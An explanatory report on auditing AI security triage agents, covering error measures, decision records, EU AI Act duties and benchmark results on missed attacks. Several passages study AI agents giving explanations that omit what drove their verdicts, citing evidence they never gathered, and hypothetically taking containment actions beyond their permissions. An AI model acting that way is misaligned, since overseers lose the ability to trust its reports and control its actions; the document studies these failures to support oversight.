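# Auditing the Decisions of AI Security Tools in Live Use

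## What do AI security tools decide, and what counts as an unusual decision?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. A detection tool sends the team an alert when recorded activity matches a suspicious pattern, such as a program that scans the network or an email that an employee has reported. Until recently, analysts used fixed rules to help them work out what most alerts meant. Vendors now sell software that closes alerts, quarantines mail and disconnects machines from the network, often before any person has looked. Auditing this software in live use means reviewing its individual decisions to determine whether they were right, what they were based on, and whether the software had permission to make them.

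### From detection to containment

In November 2021 an attacker got into a server at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois through a misconfigured database. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, reconstructs the case from the centre's logs and incident report. The attacker connected at 03:42, downloaded three files two minutes later, and then used the server to scan other machines and guess passwords. The scanning matched rules in the network monitoring tool, which raised alerts; this step is called detection. The next step is triage, the first decision on an alert, which is whether to dismiss or escalate it. Dismissal closes the alert as harmless, and usually nobody looks at it again. Escalation passes it to a human analyst. In this case the analysts confirmed that a download was malicious, blocked traffic to and from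 the server, and suspended related machines. Blocking traffic and suspending machines are examples of containment, which means limiting a suspected attack.

Software has always detected threats, and at this centre it already did some of the containing. From 2020, a router blocked the addresses behind certain alerts with no human involvement. The newest tools also triage alerts. For example, Microsoft's documentation says the Security Alert Triage Agent in Defender starts automatically whenever a supported alert appears. If the agent judges the alert a false positive, it labels and resolves it without an analyst. If it judges the alert malicious, it leaves the incident open for an analyst. The agent was generally available for emails that users report as phishing or malware. Microsoft still called it a preview for cloud alerts and a few identity alerts, such as password spraying (trying common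 passwords against many accounts).

In November 2026, Microsoft launched Perception, a platform of security agents. Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more* lists an Alert Triage Agent and an Attack Investigation Agent among the four defensive agents now generally available. *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that integrations remained in preview. A customer's automated playbooks (preset sequences of response steps) can start without a person, but the customer's team must approve high-impact actions.

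Other products contain attacks on their own. Microsoft Defender's automatic attack disruption can cut a device's communications or disable a user account during an attack, and a preview feature isolates compromised machines from the network. Microsoft says customers' security teams can undo all of these actions. It has also published an account of an attack on the company QNET that it says automatic isolation stopped, but vendors choose which successes to publicize, and those accounts would not include a wrongly isolated machine.

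Google's triage agent gives a verdict and confidence score that can determine later steps in a playbook, according to Google's *Agentic Automation*. In an example from Google's *Triage and respond to cases*, a confident "true positive" verdict triggers the isolation of a machine, and the action is "pending approval or completed" by the time the analyst sees it. Whether a person must approve the isolation first therefore depends on the customer's setup. TechInformed noted that Google's announcement gave no detailed criteria for when containment needs human approval.

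### Classifiers and triage agents

Two kinds of software make these decisions. The first is a trained classifier, such as a spam filter, a malware scanner or a card-fraud model. It computes a score from a fixed list of measurements, which its designers chose in advance, and compares the score with a threshold. Classifiers that screen alerts work the same way. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes such a filter as a function that maps a list of numbers to either "pass" or "suppress". The numbers typically represent the alert's type and severity, the time since the last alert, the importance of the machine, how analysts handled earlier alerts, and similar features. Many of the systems in the survey use ensembles of decision trees.

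A triage agent is a language-model system that searches logs and other records and then dismisses or escalates an alert. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, distinguish agents from earlier automation by their ability to choose evidence. Earlier automation may use plenty of context, but an agent can also decide to fetch more when that context leaves a question open. Google's agent runs and refines its own searches, according to Google's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*. To investigate a reported email, Microsoft's agent can open links and attachments in a safe environment, examine screenshots, consult threat intelligence and search across the organisation's security data.

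If a conventional classifier's exact version and inputs have been kept, a reviewer can normally run it again and get the same score, then judge whether the inputs and threshold suited the case. An agent, by contrast, decides what evidence to gather, so a dismissal may follow sensibly from everything it retrieved and still be wrong because of a search it never ran. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) ranks systems on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 4 and describes the top level as hard to audit. The two kinds of tool are not always clearly separate. Microsoft's attack disruption, for example, combines decision trees, neural networks and small language models.

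### Four outcomes and the base rate

Every triage decision has one of four outcomes. The tool can escalate an attack-related alert (correct), escalate a harmless one (a false alarm), dismiss a harmless one (correct), or dismiss an attack-related one, which is a missed attack. Four measures follow from the counts:

- The miss rate is the share of attack-related alerts that the tool dismisses.
- Precision is the share of escalated alerts that are in fact attack-related.
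- Dismissal reliability is the share of dismissed alerts that are in fact harmless.
- The base rate is the share of all alerts that come from real attacks. It describes the workload, not the tool.

Take an invented day with 10,000 alerts, of which 10 come from attacks, and three invented tools.

| | Dismisses everything | Tool B | Tool C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack alerts escalated | 0 | 6 | 9 |
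| Missed attacks | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| False alarms | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Harmless alerts dismissed | 9,990 | 9,790 | 9,790 |
| Accuracy | 99.90% | 97.96% | 97.99% |
| Miss rate | 100% | 40% | 10% |
| Precision | undefined | 2.9% | 4.3% |
| Dismissal reliability | 99.90% | 99.96% | 99.99% |

The tool that dismisses everything has the best accuracy and misses every attack. Dismissal reliability is hardly more use on its own, since it barely separates the useless tool from the good one. The reason is visible in the formula. Let $p$ be the base rate, $m$ the miss rate and $f$ the share of harmless alerts that the tool escalates. Then

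$$\text{dismissal reliability} = \frac{(1-p)(1-f)}{(1-p)(1-f) + p\,m}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{p(1-m)}{p(1-m) + (1-p)f}.$$

When $p$ is tiny, the term $p\,m$ is close to zero whatever $m$ is. Precision, by contrast, is dominated by the false alarms in $(1-p)f$, which far outnumber the few real attacks.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calculated how often a detector's alarms would be correct at a small site that logs a million records a day, of which 20 belong to intrusions. Even if the detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms would be correct. With one false alarm per 1,000 harmless records, the figure falls to about 2%. He also calculated the probability that a record is harmless if it raises no alarm, and found no cause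 for concern because this probability stays near 1 regardless of the detection rate. That is a problem for auditors, because the probability is near 1 even for a detector that detects nothing, so they can't use it to tell whether a detector is missing attacks.

Real base rates can be lower than the one in the invented day. In the supercomputing centre's logs, Yang and colleagues counted 115 million network alerts over four years, between 24,000 and 134,000 a day, for a SOC of nine people. About 0.01% were linked to a successful attack. This is one research institution with an unusually open network, so the figure may not apply to a bank. It also depends heavily on what counts as an attack. At least 27% of the alerts came from failed attempts, and counting those as attacks raises the base rate from 0.01% to more than 27%. Another 49% were benign triggers, where the rule correctly matched an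 event that had a legitimate business explanation. An error rate is hard to interpret until the SOC has defined what counts as an attack.

The miss rate defined above counts alerts, not intrusions. The 2021 intrusion alone set off about 1,100 alerts, so a tool could dismiss nearly all of them and the SOC would still catch the attacker through the rest. The miss rate also leaves out attacks that never raise an alert, and the network alerts could not reveal 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period.

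### Why a missed attack is the harder error to see

The usual argument for treating the two errors differently is that a missed attack does more harm than a false alarm. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that investigate incidents, gives detecting attacks three times the weight of rejecting false alarms in its main triage score, on the grounds that a missed attack lets the intruder keep access and perhaps steal data, while a false alarm wastes an analyst's time. For the same reason, Ndichu and colleagues propose suppressing as many alerts as possible while keeping the miss rate within a fixed limit, which they put at typically under 2% in production.

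For auditing, how visible an error is matters at least as much as how serious it is. An analyst who investigates a false alarm finds nothing and records that, but a missed attack leaves the queue. In Microsoft's workflow, for example, alerts stay open if the agent judges them malicious and are resolved if it judges them harmless. A team that reviews only its open incidents can therefore calculate the agent's precision but not its miss rate. The team may discover a missed attack later, if the attacker triggers another rule or does visible damage, but by then the dismissal has had its effect.

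False alarms still do harm. Axelsson expected the person on duty to learn to ignore a low-precision alarm. Ndichu and colleagues report that analysts under a constant stream of poor alerts fall back on blanket suppression rules and skim by severity. Enough false alarms will therefore cause analysts to miss attacks, so a tool that escalates everything only shifts the misses from itself to them.

Isolating a machine to contain an attack takes it off the network. If the isolation was needless, the error is disruptive but hard to overlook, because the machine's owner will probably complain within the hour. That may be why Microsoft defines the "confidence" of attack disruption as precision and claims to keep it at 99% or higher for containment actions. This figure covers only the actions the software took, so it doesn't measure how many attacks the software left alone.

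### Five senses of "unusual"

People who want to audit a tool often ask for its unusual decisions. "Unusual" can mean at least five things, and each requires a different comparison.

1. The decision is wrong. It differs from the reference label, meaning the answer that reviewers score it against, such as the verdict of an expert who has not seen the tool's own.
2. The input is unlike past inputs. The alert concerns a program, a machine or a pattern of activity that the tool has rarely or never met.
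3. The decision is inconsistent with the tool's own earlier decisions. It dismissed fifty near-identical alerts last month and escalated this one, or gave two verdicts on the same alert.
4. The evidence gathered does not support the decision. An agent closes an alert after its searches return no records, a habit that Tsegai and colleagues observed repeatedly.
5. The decision lies outside the tool's authority. The tool took an action that its permissions or its owners' rules did not allow.

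Only the first of these is about error. For example, Tsegai and colleagues built a test from four days of recorded network activity, in which a single rule about encrypted connections produced 276 alerts. Of these, 273 were harmless and 3 belonged to attacks. If a tool dismisses all 276, its inputs are familiar, its decisions are consistent, and it is right 98.9% of the time, but it misses three attacks. If it instead dismisses 275 and escalates one of the three, the escalation is correct but inconsistent with its other decisions on this rule. A filter for inconsistent decisions would flag that correct escalation and miss the two remaining errors.

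Similarly, a verdict can lack evidence and still be correct. The tool that dismisses everything investigates nothing, yet 9,990 of its 10,000 verdicts are right. Because attacks are so rare, dismissals made without evidence are usually correct, and an auditor who checks only whether verdicts were right will take a long time to discover that the tool makes them.

People set the rules for what an AI security tool may do, so the same action can be authorised in one SOC and unauthorised in another. Help Net Security's *Elastic puts AI agents to work on the SOC alert backlog* (2026) describes Elastic's AlertZero, a set of agents in technical preview that can propose to close a false positive or isolate a machine. In Manual mode, an analyst must approve the action first. In Supervised mode, the agents may take selected actions without approval, and analysts review the results afterwards. Microsoft's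 triage agent has a narrower remit. For cloud and identity alerts, it needs permission to read security data and manage alerts, and these permissions would not let it isolate a machine. If it did so anyway, the action would be unauthorised even if the machine was compromised.

### Reviewing a decision and testing a model

A test before release measures a model's average performance on cases whose answers the testers already know. The result depends on the mix of cases. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 classified 98 of 100 alerts correctly, but half of those alerts were real attacks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet recognised all 50 attacks in the same set and wrongly flagged 4 of the 50 harmless alerts, which makes its precision 93%. At the same rates, it would escalate all 10 attacks in the invented day of 10,000 alerts, along with about 800 harmless alerts. Its precision would fall to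 about 1% because only 0.1% of that day's alerts are attacks, compared with half of the test set.

To review a decision, a reviewer takes one alert that the tool has already handled and checks whether the verdict was right and what supported it. A good test score can't replace this check, because a model with a 2% miss rate still misses some attacks, and the score doesn't identify which ones. A reviewer who finds one bad dismissal also can't tell from that alone how common such dismissals are.

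Vendors test their tools before release and also audit them in live use. Microsoft tries new attack-disruption detectors in an audit mode before broad release, and experts continue to review what the detectors do in production. Google continuously compares its agent's verdicts with those of human analysts who investigate the same alerts. Auditing in live use is harder in one respect, because cases don't come with reference labels as they do in a benchmark. Someone has to establish each label afterwards from whatever evidence has survived.

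## What must be on record before a decision can be reviewed?

The evidence that survives is mostly what the software stored when it made the decision. A decision record is the stored inputs, searches, results, versions, verdict and actions for one decision. A trained classifier's record can be short, with the measurements, the model version, the score and the threshold. A triage agent's record must also include the agent's searches and their results.

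### The fields of a decision record

| Field | Question it lets a reviewer answer |
|---|---|
| The alert as received, with its time and the rule that raised it | What did the tool have to start from? |
| Every query, with its exact arguments and the time it ran | What did the tool look for, and what did it never look for? |
| The data each query returned, and whether the query worked | What evidence did the tool have? |
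| Versions of the model, the prompt and the search tools | Which system made this decision? |
| Verdict | Did the tool dismiss the alert or escalate it? |
| Confidence | Did the score clear the threshold for acting without a person? |
| Stated reasons | Which factual claims can the reviewer check? |
| Actions, with the account that took them and any approval | What did the tool change, and did it have permission? |
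| Later human changes, with name, time and reason | Who disagreed, and why? |

Commercial products already store much of this. Microsoft's triage agent attaches its verdict, reasons and main evidence to each incident, shows its steps as a decision tree, and writes to a separate audit log. Microsoft recommends giving the agent its own identity. If it runs under an analyst's account instead, a reviewer may struggle to tell which one closed an alert. The people who monitor the agent also need at least the same permissions as the agent, since they must be able to open a reported email to check what the agent concluded from it.

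How reliable a field is as evidence depends on which part of the system writes it. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes a triage system in which several language-model agents share a fixed set of search tools. Each tool accepts arguments in a declared format and returns structured data, and the system logs every exchange. Because the surrounding software can write such a log, it is better evidence than the model's own account. If the model's explanation mentions a check of the login history that never happened, the log would contain no matching search.

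Storage is seldom a good reason to leave fields out. CORTEX processed about 23,600 tokens (word fragments) per alert. At that rate, the hypothetical day of 10,000 alerts would involve 236 million tokens, or roughly a gigabyte of text at four characters per token. The underlying security logs are usually far larger.

Someone should also compare the number of alerts with the number of records. Microsoft's agent, for example, doesn't triage alerts that a customer's tuning rule (a fixed rule that closes certain alerts automatically) has already resolved, so those alerts leave the queue with no agent decision to review.

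### Empty searches and failed searches

A search that runs properly and matches nothing is evidence. If the login logs are complete and a correct query finds no login to an account after midnight, nobody logged in to it after midnight. A failed search provides no evidence about the account, but the model can receive the same empty list in both cases. A search can fail because the connection timed out, the agent lacked permission to read the table, or the log source stopped sending data two days earlier. The query may also name a field that doesn't exist, in which case some search tools return an error and others return zero rows.

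For each search, the record needs a row count and a status showing whether the search completed and found records, completed and found none, or failed with a particular error. The status won't reveal a misspelt field name if the tool responds by returning zero rows, because the query still completes. Software can catch many of these cases by checking field names against the table before the query runs. It can also store how many records the table held for the period before any filter was applied. A reviewer can then distinguish a search that found no matches among 40,000 login records, which may mean something, from one that found none because the logs were empty.

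Verdicts need the same distinction. Wei and colleagues let their system label an alert "Undetermined" when the evidence is insufficient, which is better than forcing a guess. But "Undetermined" is one of four subtypes of "non-actionable", alongside benign activity and two kinds of false positive. A SOC that stores only the top-level verdict would record undetermined alerts the same way as harmless ones.

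### Why the record should be append-only

Append-only storage lets software add entries but not change or delete them. A correction becomes a new entry that refers to the old one. Suppose an agent dismisses an alert on Monday and an analyst reopens it on Thursday and identifies a real attack. If the analyst's verdict overwrites the agent's, the missed attack will appear in the statistics as a correct decision by the agent.

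Microsoft's feedback page avoids this problem by listing the agent's original classification next to the analyst's change, along with the analyst's identity, comments and the date. If a customer removes the agent, all of that feedback is lost, but the history of triaged incidents remains. A SOC that expects to review old decisions should copy the feedback elsewhere before removing the agent.

Intruders have their own reasons to edit records. A common defence is a hash chain. A hash function $H$ turns data into a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. The system stores each entry $e_i$ with a fingerprint that also depends on the previous one:

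$$h_i = H(e_i, h_{i-1}).$$

If someone alters entry 3, $h_3$ and every later fingerprint no longer match. An intruder who controls the whole store could recompute them all, so the SOC has to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint somewhere the intruder can't reach. The chain can reveal changes to a stored entry, but it can't show that the entry was accurate when the system stored it.

Decision records also contain personal data, such as email text and login locations, so a SOC usually can't keep everything forever. Wei and colleagues replaced usernames, machine names and addresses in their research dataset with pseudonyms while preserving its structure. That works for research, but reviewers of a live decision will often need the real values. One compromise is to delete the sensitive content on a fixed schedule, log the deletion, and keep the verdict and the fingerprint.

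### Reviewing one dismissal

Take an invented alert. At 02:14 someone logs in to a finance employee's account from a country where the employee has never logged in before. The agent runs two searches and closes the alert at 02:40 with a confidence of 0.93. It gives two reasons: the account showed no further activity, and the address probably belongs to a VPN, a service that routes a person's traffic through another location. The record holds these searches:

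| Search | Arguments | Status | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account activity | `acount_id = 4471`, 02:00 to 02:40 | Completed | 0 rows |
| Address reputation | The login address | Completed | Not on any blocklist |

The reviewer writes down the explanation's two factual claims, that the account did nothing after the login and that the address belongs to a VPN, before opening the evidence, because a fluent explanation is easy to accept as a whole.

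The next step is to check the cited evidence. The activity search covers the period from 02:00, so it would have returned at least the suspicious login at 02:14 if the logs were complete and the search had worked. Zero rows therefore can't mean that the account was quiet. The search arguments show that the field name is missing a "c", which explains the empty result. No search supports the VPN claim, and an address can be absent from every blocklist without belonging to a VPN.

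The reviewer then looks for evidence that a competent analyst would have checked and the agent didn't. Here that includes the account's activity under the correct field name, the company's list of VPN addresses, and whether the login passed a second authentication step. With the field name spelled correctly, the activity search returns 14 records. One shows that at 02:31 someone created a rule forwarding the employee's mail to an outside address.

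Before blaming the agent for missing the forwarding rule, the reviewer has to check when the record of that rule reached the search system. If it arrived at 03:00, even a correct search at 02:39 would not have found it. The agent would still be at fault for relying on a broken search, but not for missing that record.

The reviewer judges the verdict last, because a reviewer who starts from the outcome can easily excuse bad evidence when the verdict happens to be right, or condemn a sensible search that happened to miss something. In this case, the agent dismissed a real attack. If the corrected search had instead shown an ordinary VPN session by the employee, the verdict would have been right, but the agent's evidence for it would have been just as poor.

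The review then goes into the record. *AI Decision Review Guidelines*, a template for SOCs, has fields for the tool's decision and confidence, the analyst's corrected outcome, the reason for the override, the context that the tool lacked, and the analyst's own confidence. It has a single yes-or-no field for whether the decision was correct. Separate fields for the verdict and the evidence would be better, since one can be right when the other is wrong. The template asks for structured feedback when an analyst finds a discrepancy or room for improvement. A SOC should also log the reviews in which the analyst agreed with the tool, because calculating an error rate requires the total number of decisions reviewed.

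### Why running the agent again may give a different answer

Reviewers can't reliably reconstruct a decision by running the agent again on the same alert, although storing only the alert would be cheaper. A language model normally chooses each token at random from a set of probable ones, so the same alert can lead to different searches. Vendors can reduce the randomness, but small rounding differences between runs on shared hardware can still change which token the model chooses when two are almost equally probable.

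These differences compound because each search affects the next. CORTEX made 3.1 tool calls per alert on average. If each of three searches had an independent 95% chance of matching the original run, all three would match $0.95^3 \approx 86\%$ of the time.

The system also changes between runs. A vendor may replace the model or edit the prompt. Microsoft's agent can turn an analyst's feedback about an email into a stored "lesson", which then influences its verdicts on similar emails. The agent could therefore dismiss an email in March and escalate an identical one in June, even if the underlying model hasn't changed. To explain the March verdict, a reviewer needs to know which lessons were in use in March. Wei and colleagues' system avoids this problem because it carries no information from one alert to the next, but this also prevents it from learning from earlier cases.

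Evidence also expires. Phishing pages go offline, blocklists gain new addresses, and SOCs delete old logs to save money. If the SOC in the invented case kept login logs for 30 days, a reviewer on day 40 could still spot the misspelt field but could not find out whether the account was compromised.

A reviewer can partly solve this problem by replaying the decision, giving the same model version the same prompt and the stored search results, with no live searches. If 19 of 20 replays end in dismissal and one in escalation, the verdict was fairly stable given that evidence. This helps to separate a chance error from a consistent one, though it doesn't reveal what happened inside the original run. If the model issues a search query during a replay that it didn't issue the first time, the record has no result to return.

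### What a written explanation can prove

A plain-language explanation is the easiest part of a decision record to read and probably the easiest to trust too much. In *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object to tools that output only a label, because analysts then have no reasoning to verify. Long explanations are slow to generate, so the researchers train models to write short ones. A language model first writes an explanation of 10 to 15 steps for each training alert. An algorithm then scores each step by how strongly changes to that step affect the label's probability, and keeps the three to five steps with the highest scores relative to their length. Other models learn to write similar short explanations as bullet points, followed by a label.

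Zhao and colleagues describe the result as auditable. The bullets are quicker to check than a page of text, but the scores come from the base model that prepared the training data, so they don't establish what influences the models that later triage the alerts. Compression can also remove information an auditor needs. A step such as "the activity search returned an error" may barely affect the label but would be the most important line in the record.

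Experiments outside security have tested whether models disclose what influenced them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

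In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models reversed pairs of questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X, without planting hints. Models sometimes gave the same answer to both and wrote a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful in this way on 13% of pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning on only 0.04%.

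The same model can therefore look very good or quite poor depending on whether the test checks for contradictory answers to a reversed question or for explanations that omit an outside influence. Neither experiment used security alerts, and the models are now old, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current triage agents. An agent in a SOC could still omit an influence from its explanation, though. It might dismiss an alert because its severity label was "low", or because an attacker named a file `approved_by_IT`, and then cite normal login times as the reason.

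A written explanation puts the tool's claims on record, where a reviewer can check them. If the tool writes that the account showed no further activity but the logs contain 14 records of it, the explanation is wrong regardless of what produced the verdict. The explanation can't prove that the agent ran a search, so the reviewer needs the tool log for that. It also can't prove that the stated reasons caused the verdict. A reviewer can partially test this by replaying the decision without a cited piece of evidence to see whether the verdict changes. If the agent keeps dismissing the alert without the blocklist result, the verdict didn't depend on that result, even if the explanation cites it.

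### Legal duties on logging and oversight

The EU AI Act imposes logging and oversight duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12, whose text is on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page, such a system must technically allow the automatic recording of events over its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification;
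- helping the provider to monitor the system once it is on the market;
- letting deployers, the organisations that use the system, monitor how it operates.

Article 12 sets minimum log contents for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. These logs must include the time of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. For other systems, the Act doesn't specify which data to record (aai-institute, *Record-keeping*).

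*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions is not enough to comply when people and a high-risk system work together. It attributes many serious failures to confusion over who was responsible for what and whether anyone exercised oversight. This is one reading of the law, and no court has to follow it, but it is still a good practical reason to record approvals and human changes.

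Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated answer despite evidence against it. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, but for remote biometric identification, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

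Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor the system according to its instructions for use. Deployers must also keep any automatic logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital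 Omnibus* (2026), a system on the market by the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities have a separate rule.

Even after those dates, most SOC tools will probably fall outside the high-risk class. The Annex III entry most likely to cover them is critical infrastructure, which includes AI used as a safety component in, for example, electricity supply or critical digital infrastructure. Recital 55, as quoted by the Austrian regulator RTR, excludes components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes". Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital doesn't create an exemption on its own.

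The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page applies the exclusion to a system that monitors energy-grid networks for intrusions. That system only alerts security staff and runs independently of the technology that controls the grid. An agent that could isolate a grid-control computer would be harder to classify, because isolating one by mistake might affect the electricity supply. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning of the Act.

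A security tool can also become high-risk through the product rules in Annex I. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* reports that the Commission treated AI-based cybersecurity components in internet-connected devices as high-risk. The Omnibus narrows this route by tying a "safety function" to the provider's intention to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, so a component that protects only data may no longer qualify.

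Annex III also lists employment, and the European Commission's *Employment* page includes systems that make decisions affecting the terms of someone's work. If an employer bought a tool to detect stolen accounts and also used it to decide which staff to discipline, the employer could no longer claim that the tool's purpose was solely cybersecurity.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends in its incident-response guide, *SP 800-61 Revision 3* (2025), that organisations record what they do during an investigation and preserve the integrity and provenance of those records. Append-only storage is one way to do that. Zhao and colleagues cite the guide as saying that AI triage systems "must" maintain auditability, but the guide only makes recommendations. In December 2025, NIST published a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general cybersecurity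 framework to AI and has a part on using AI for defence. NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies, so a SOC that wants all the fields of a decision record will usually have to write them into its contract with the vendor.

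## Where do AI triage agents go wrong, and what signs do they leave?

A SOC that keeps full decision records can compare an agent's wrong dismissals with its right ones. Tsegai and colleagues did this for thousands of investigations with ALERT-BENCH, their benchmark from October 2026. They replayed four days of recorded logs, which included a staged attack, into Wazuh, an open-source system that collects logs and raises alerts. An agent received one alert at a time and had to decide what else to look up, using four search tools and a list of the network's machines. The agents couldn't see the dataset's annotations, which identified the alerts that came from the attack.

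The sample had 1,247 alerts, of which 225 were attack-related. Most of the harmless ones came from successful mail logins, encrypted connections and generic notices from the network monitor.

### Five ways of investigating

Tsegai and colleagues compared five common ways of organising a model's reasoning, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the same tools for each. Each method investigated every alert once, for a total of 6,235 investigations. Some counts in this table are calculated from the rates they report.

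| Method | How it investigates | Missed attacks (of 225) | Miss rate | False alarms (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Up to three searches, then a verdict | 91 | 40.4% | 1 |
| ReAct | Up to five searches, each chosen in light of the last result | 116 | 51.6% | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Three separate ReAct investigations and a majority vote | 122 | 54.2% | 3 |
| Self-Refine | An investigation, then a critique and revision of its own verdict | 115 | 51.1% | 65 |
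| Chain-of-Verification | An investigation, then checking questions that it answers itself | 158 | 70.2% | 69 |

Even the best method dismissed two attack alerts in five. Using more computation didn't help. Direct-Prompt used about 5,000 tokens per alert and missed the fewest attacks, while Chain-of-Verification used about 33,000 and missed the most, partly because its self-review reversed many correct verdicts.

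Self-Consistency sent only 8.5% of alerts to analysts, the lowest share of the five, but it dismissed more than half of the attack alerts. A SOC that judges an agent by how much work it saves would still rate it highly.

Most of the missed attacks were recognisable. At least one method escalated 199 of the 225 attacks. All five methods missed the other 26, though only about 9 would be expected if their misses were independent. Once the researchers masked the timestamp and process number, only three attack alerts had a log line that also appeared in harmless activity.

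### Searches that return nothing

The clearest difference between caught and missed attacks was whether the agent's searches had found anything. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, but 30.3% when at least one did. The corresponding rates were 96.2% and 37.6% for Self-Refine, and 80.0% and 27.6% for Direct-Prompt. For harmless alerts, dismissal rates differed by at most 2.8 percentage points between the two cases.

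Direct-Prompt and ReAct are useful to compare because they differ mainly in how long they keep searching. The published percentages imply that each missed 47 attacks in investigations where a search returned records. In investigations where no search returned records, Direct-Prompt missed 44 attacks and ReAct missed 69. These investigations therefore account for the whole difference of 25 missed attacks between the two methods.

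Further searching often made triage worse. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results. None of the five methods had a step to check whether it had searched enough before closing an alert.

Part of this correlation may have another cause. Some attacks may leave few related records and also look innocent, so the agent would have dismissed them anyway. A firmer test would be to replay investigations that had found records, with the results replaced by empty lists, and count how many verdicts changed.

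An agent ought to search harder before a dismissal than before an escalation, since an analyst will check the escalation. The five methods didn't do so consistently. The number of searches before a dismissal was between 0.86 and 1.25 times the number before an escalation. In four of the five methods, fewer of the searches before a dismissal had returned records:

| Method | Searches with records, before dismissal | Before escalation |
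|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0.92 | 1.24 |
| Self-Consistency | 2.84 | 3.66 |
| Self-Refine | 1.35 | 1.61 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 1.68 | 2.55 |

These averages are less useful to a reviewer than the finding about empty searches. The gaps are small and partly reflect that same finding, since an agent that finds records is more likely to escalate an attack. A SOC could still calculate the same ratio for its own agent. A ratio well below 1 would mean that the agent closes alerts on less evidence than it escalates them on.

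### Testing a review trigger

A review trigger is a rule that picks out certain decisions for a person to check. An obvious trigger is to review every dismissal in which no search returned a record. Across all five methods, there were 1,148 such dismissals, of which 211 were missed attacks and 937 were correct. There were 602 missed attacks and about 5,560 dismissals in total, so reviewers would read 21% of the dismissals and find 35% of the missed attacks.

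That is better than chance, but not by much. Reviewers who picked 1,148 dismissals at random would expect to find about 124 missed attacks. The table below shows what the trigger actually detects.

| Investigations | Attack-related | Harmless | Share attack-related |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, before any verdict | 1,125 | 5,110 | 18.0% |
| Dismissed, no records found | 211 | 937 | 18.4% |
| Dismissed, some records found | 391 | 4,020 | 8.9% |

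Before an agent looked at an alert, there was an 18.0% chance that it came from the attack. Among alerts that an agent dismissed after finding no records, the chance was 18.4%, so these dismissals gave the SOC no reason to think an alert was harmless. When an agent based its dismissal on at least some records, the chance was roughly half what it had been before the review.

The trigger also works better for some agent designs than others. It would have exposed 59% of ReAct's misses and 48% of Direct-Prompt's, but only 17% of the combined misses from Self-Consistency and Chain-of-Verification. Self-Consistency runs three investigations per alert, so it almost always finds something, and most of its mistakes look better supported.

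The yield would be far lower in a live SOC. The trigger flagged 18.8% of the attack investigations and 18.3% of the harmless ones. At those rates, on the hypothetical day with 10,000 alerts and 10 attacks, it would flag about 1,830 dismissals, including two missed attacks. It would leave about three other missed attacks unflagged. No team is going to read 1,830 records a day to find two attacks, even though the trigger does nearly twice as well as picking dismissals at random.

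It therefore makes more sense to have software act on the trigger first. The system can search again over a longer period or for a related account, and leave the alert open if it still finds nothing. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov built a workflow that allows this in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2025). Its final step can return "malicious", "benign" or "uncertain", or request another round of investigation. However, the researchers limited it to two rounds and tried it on only one hypothetical alert.

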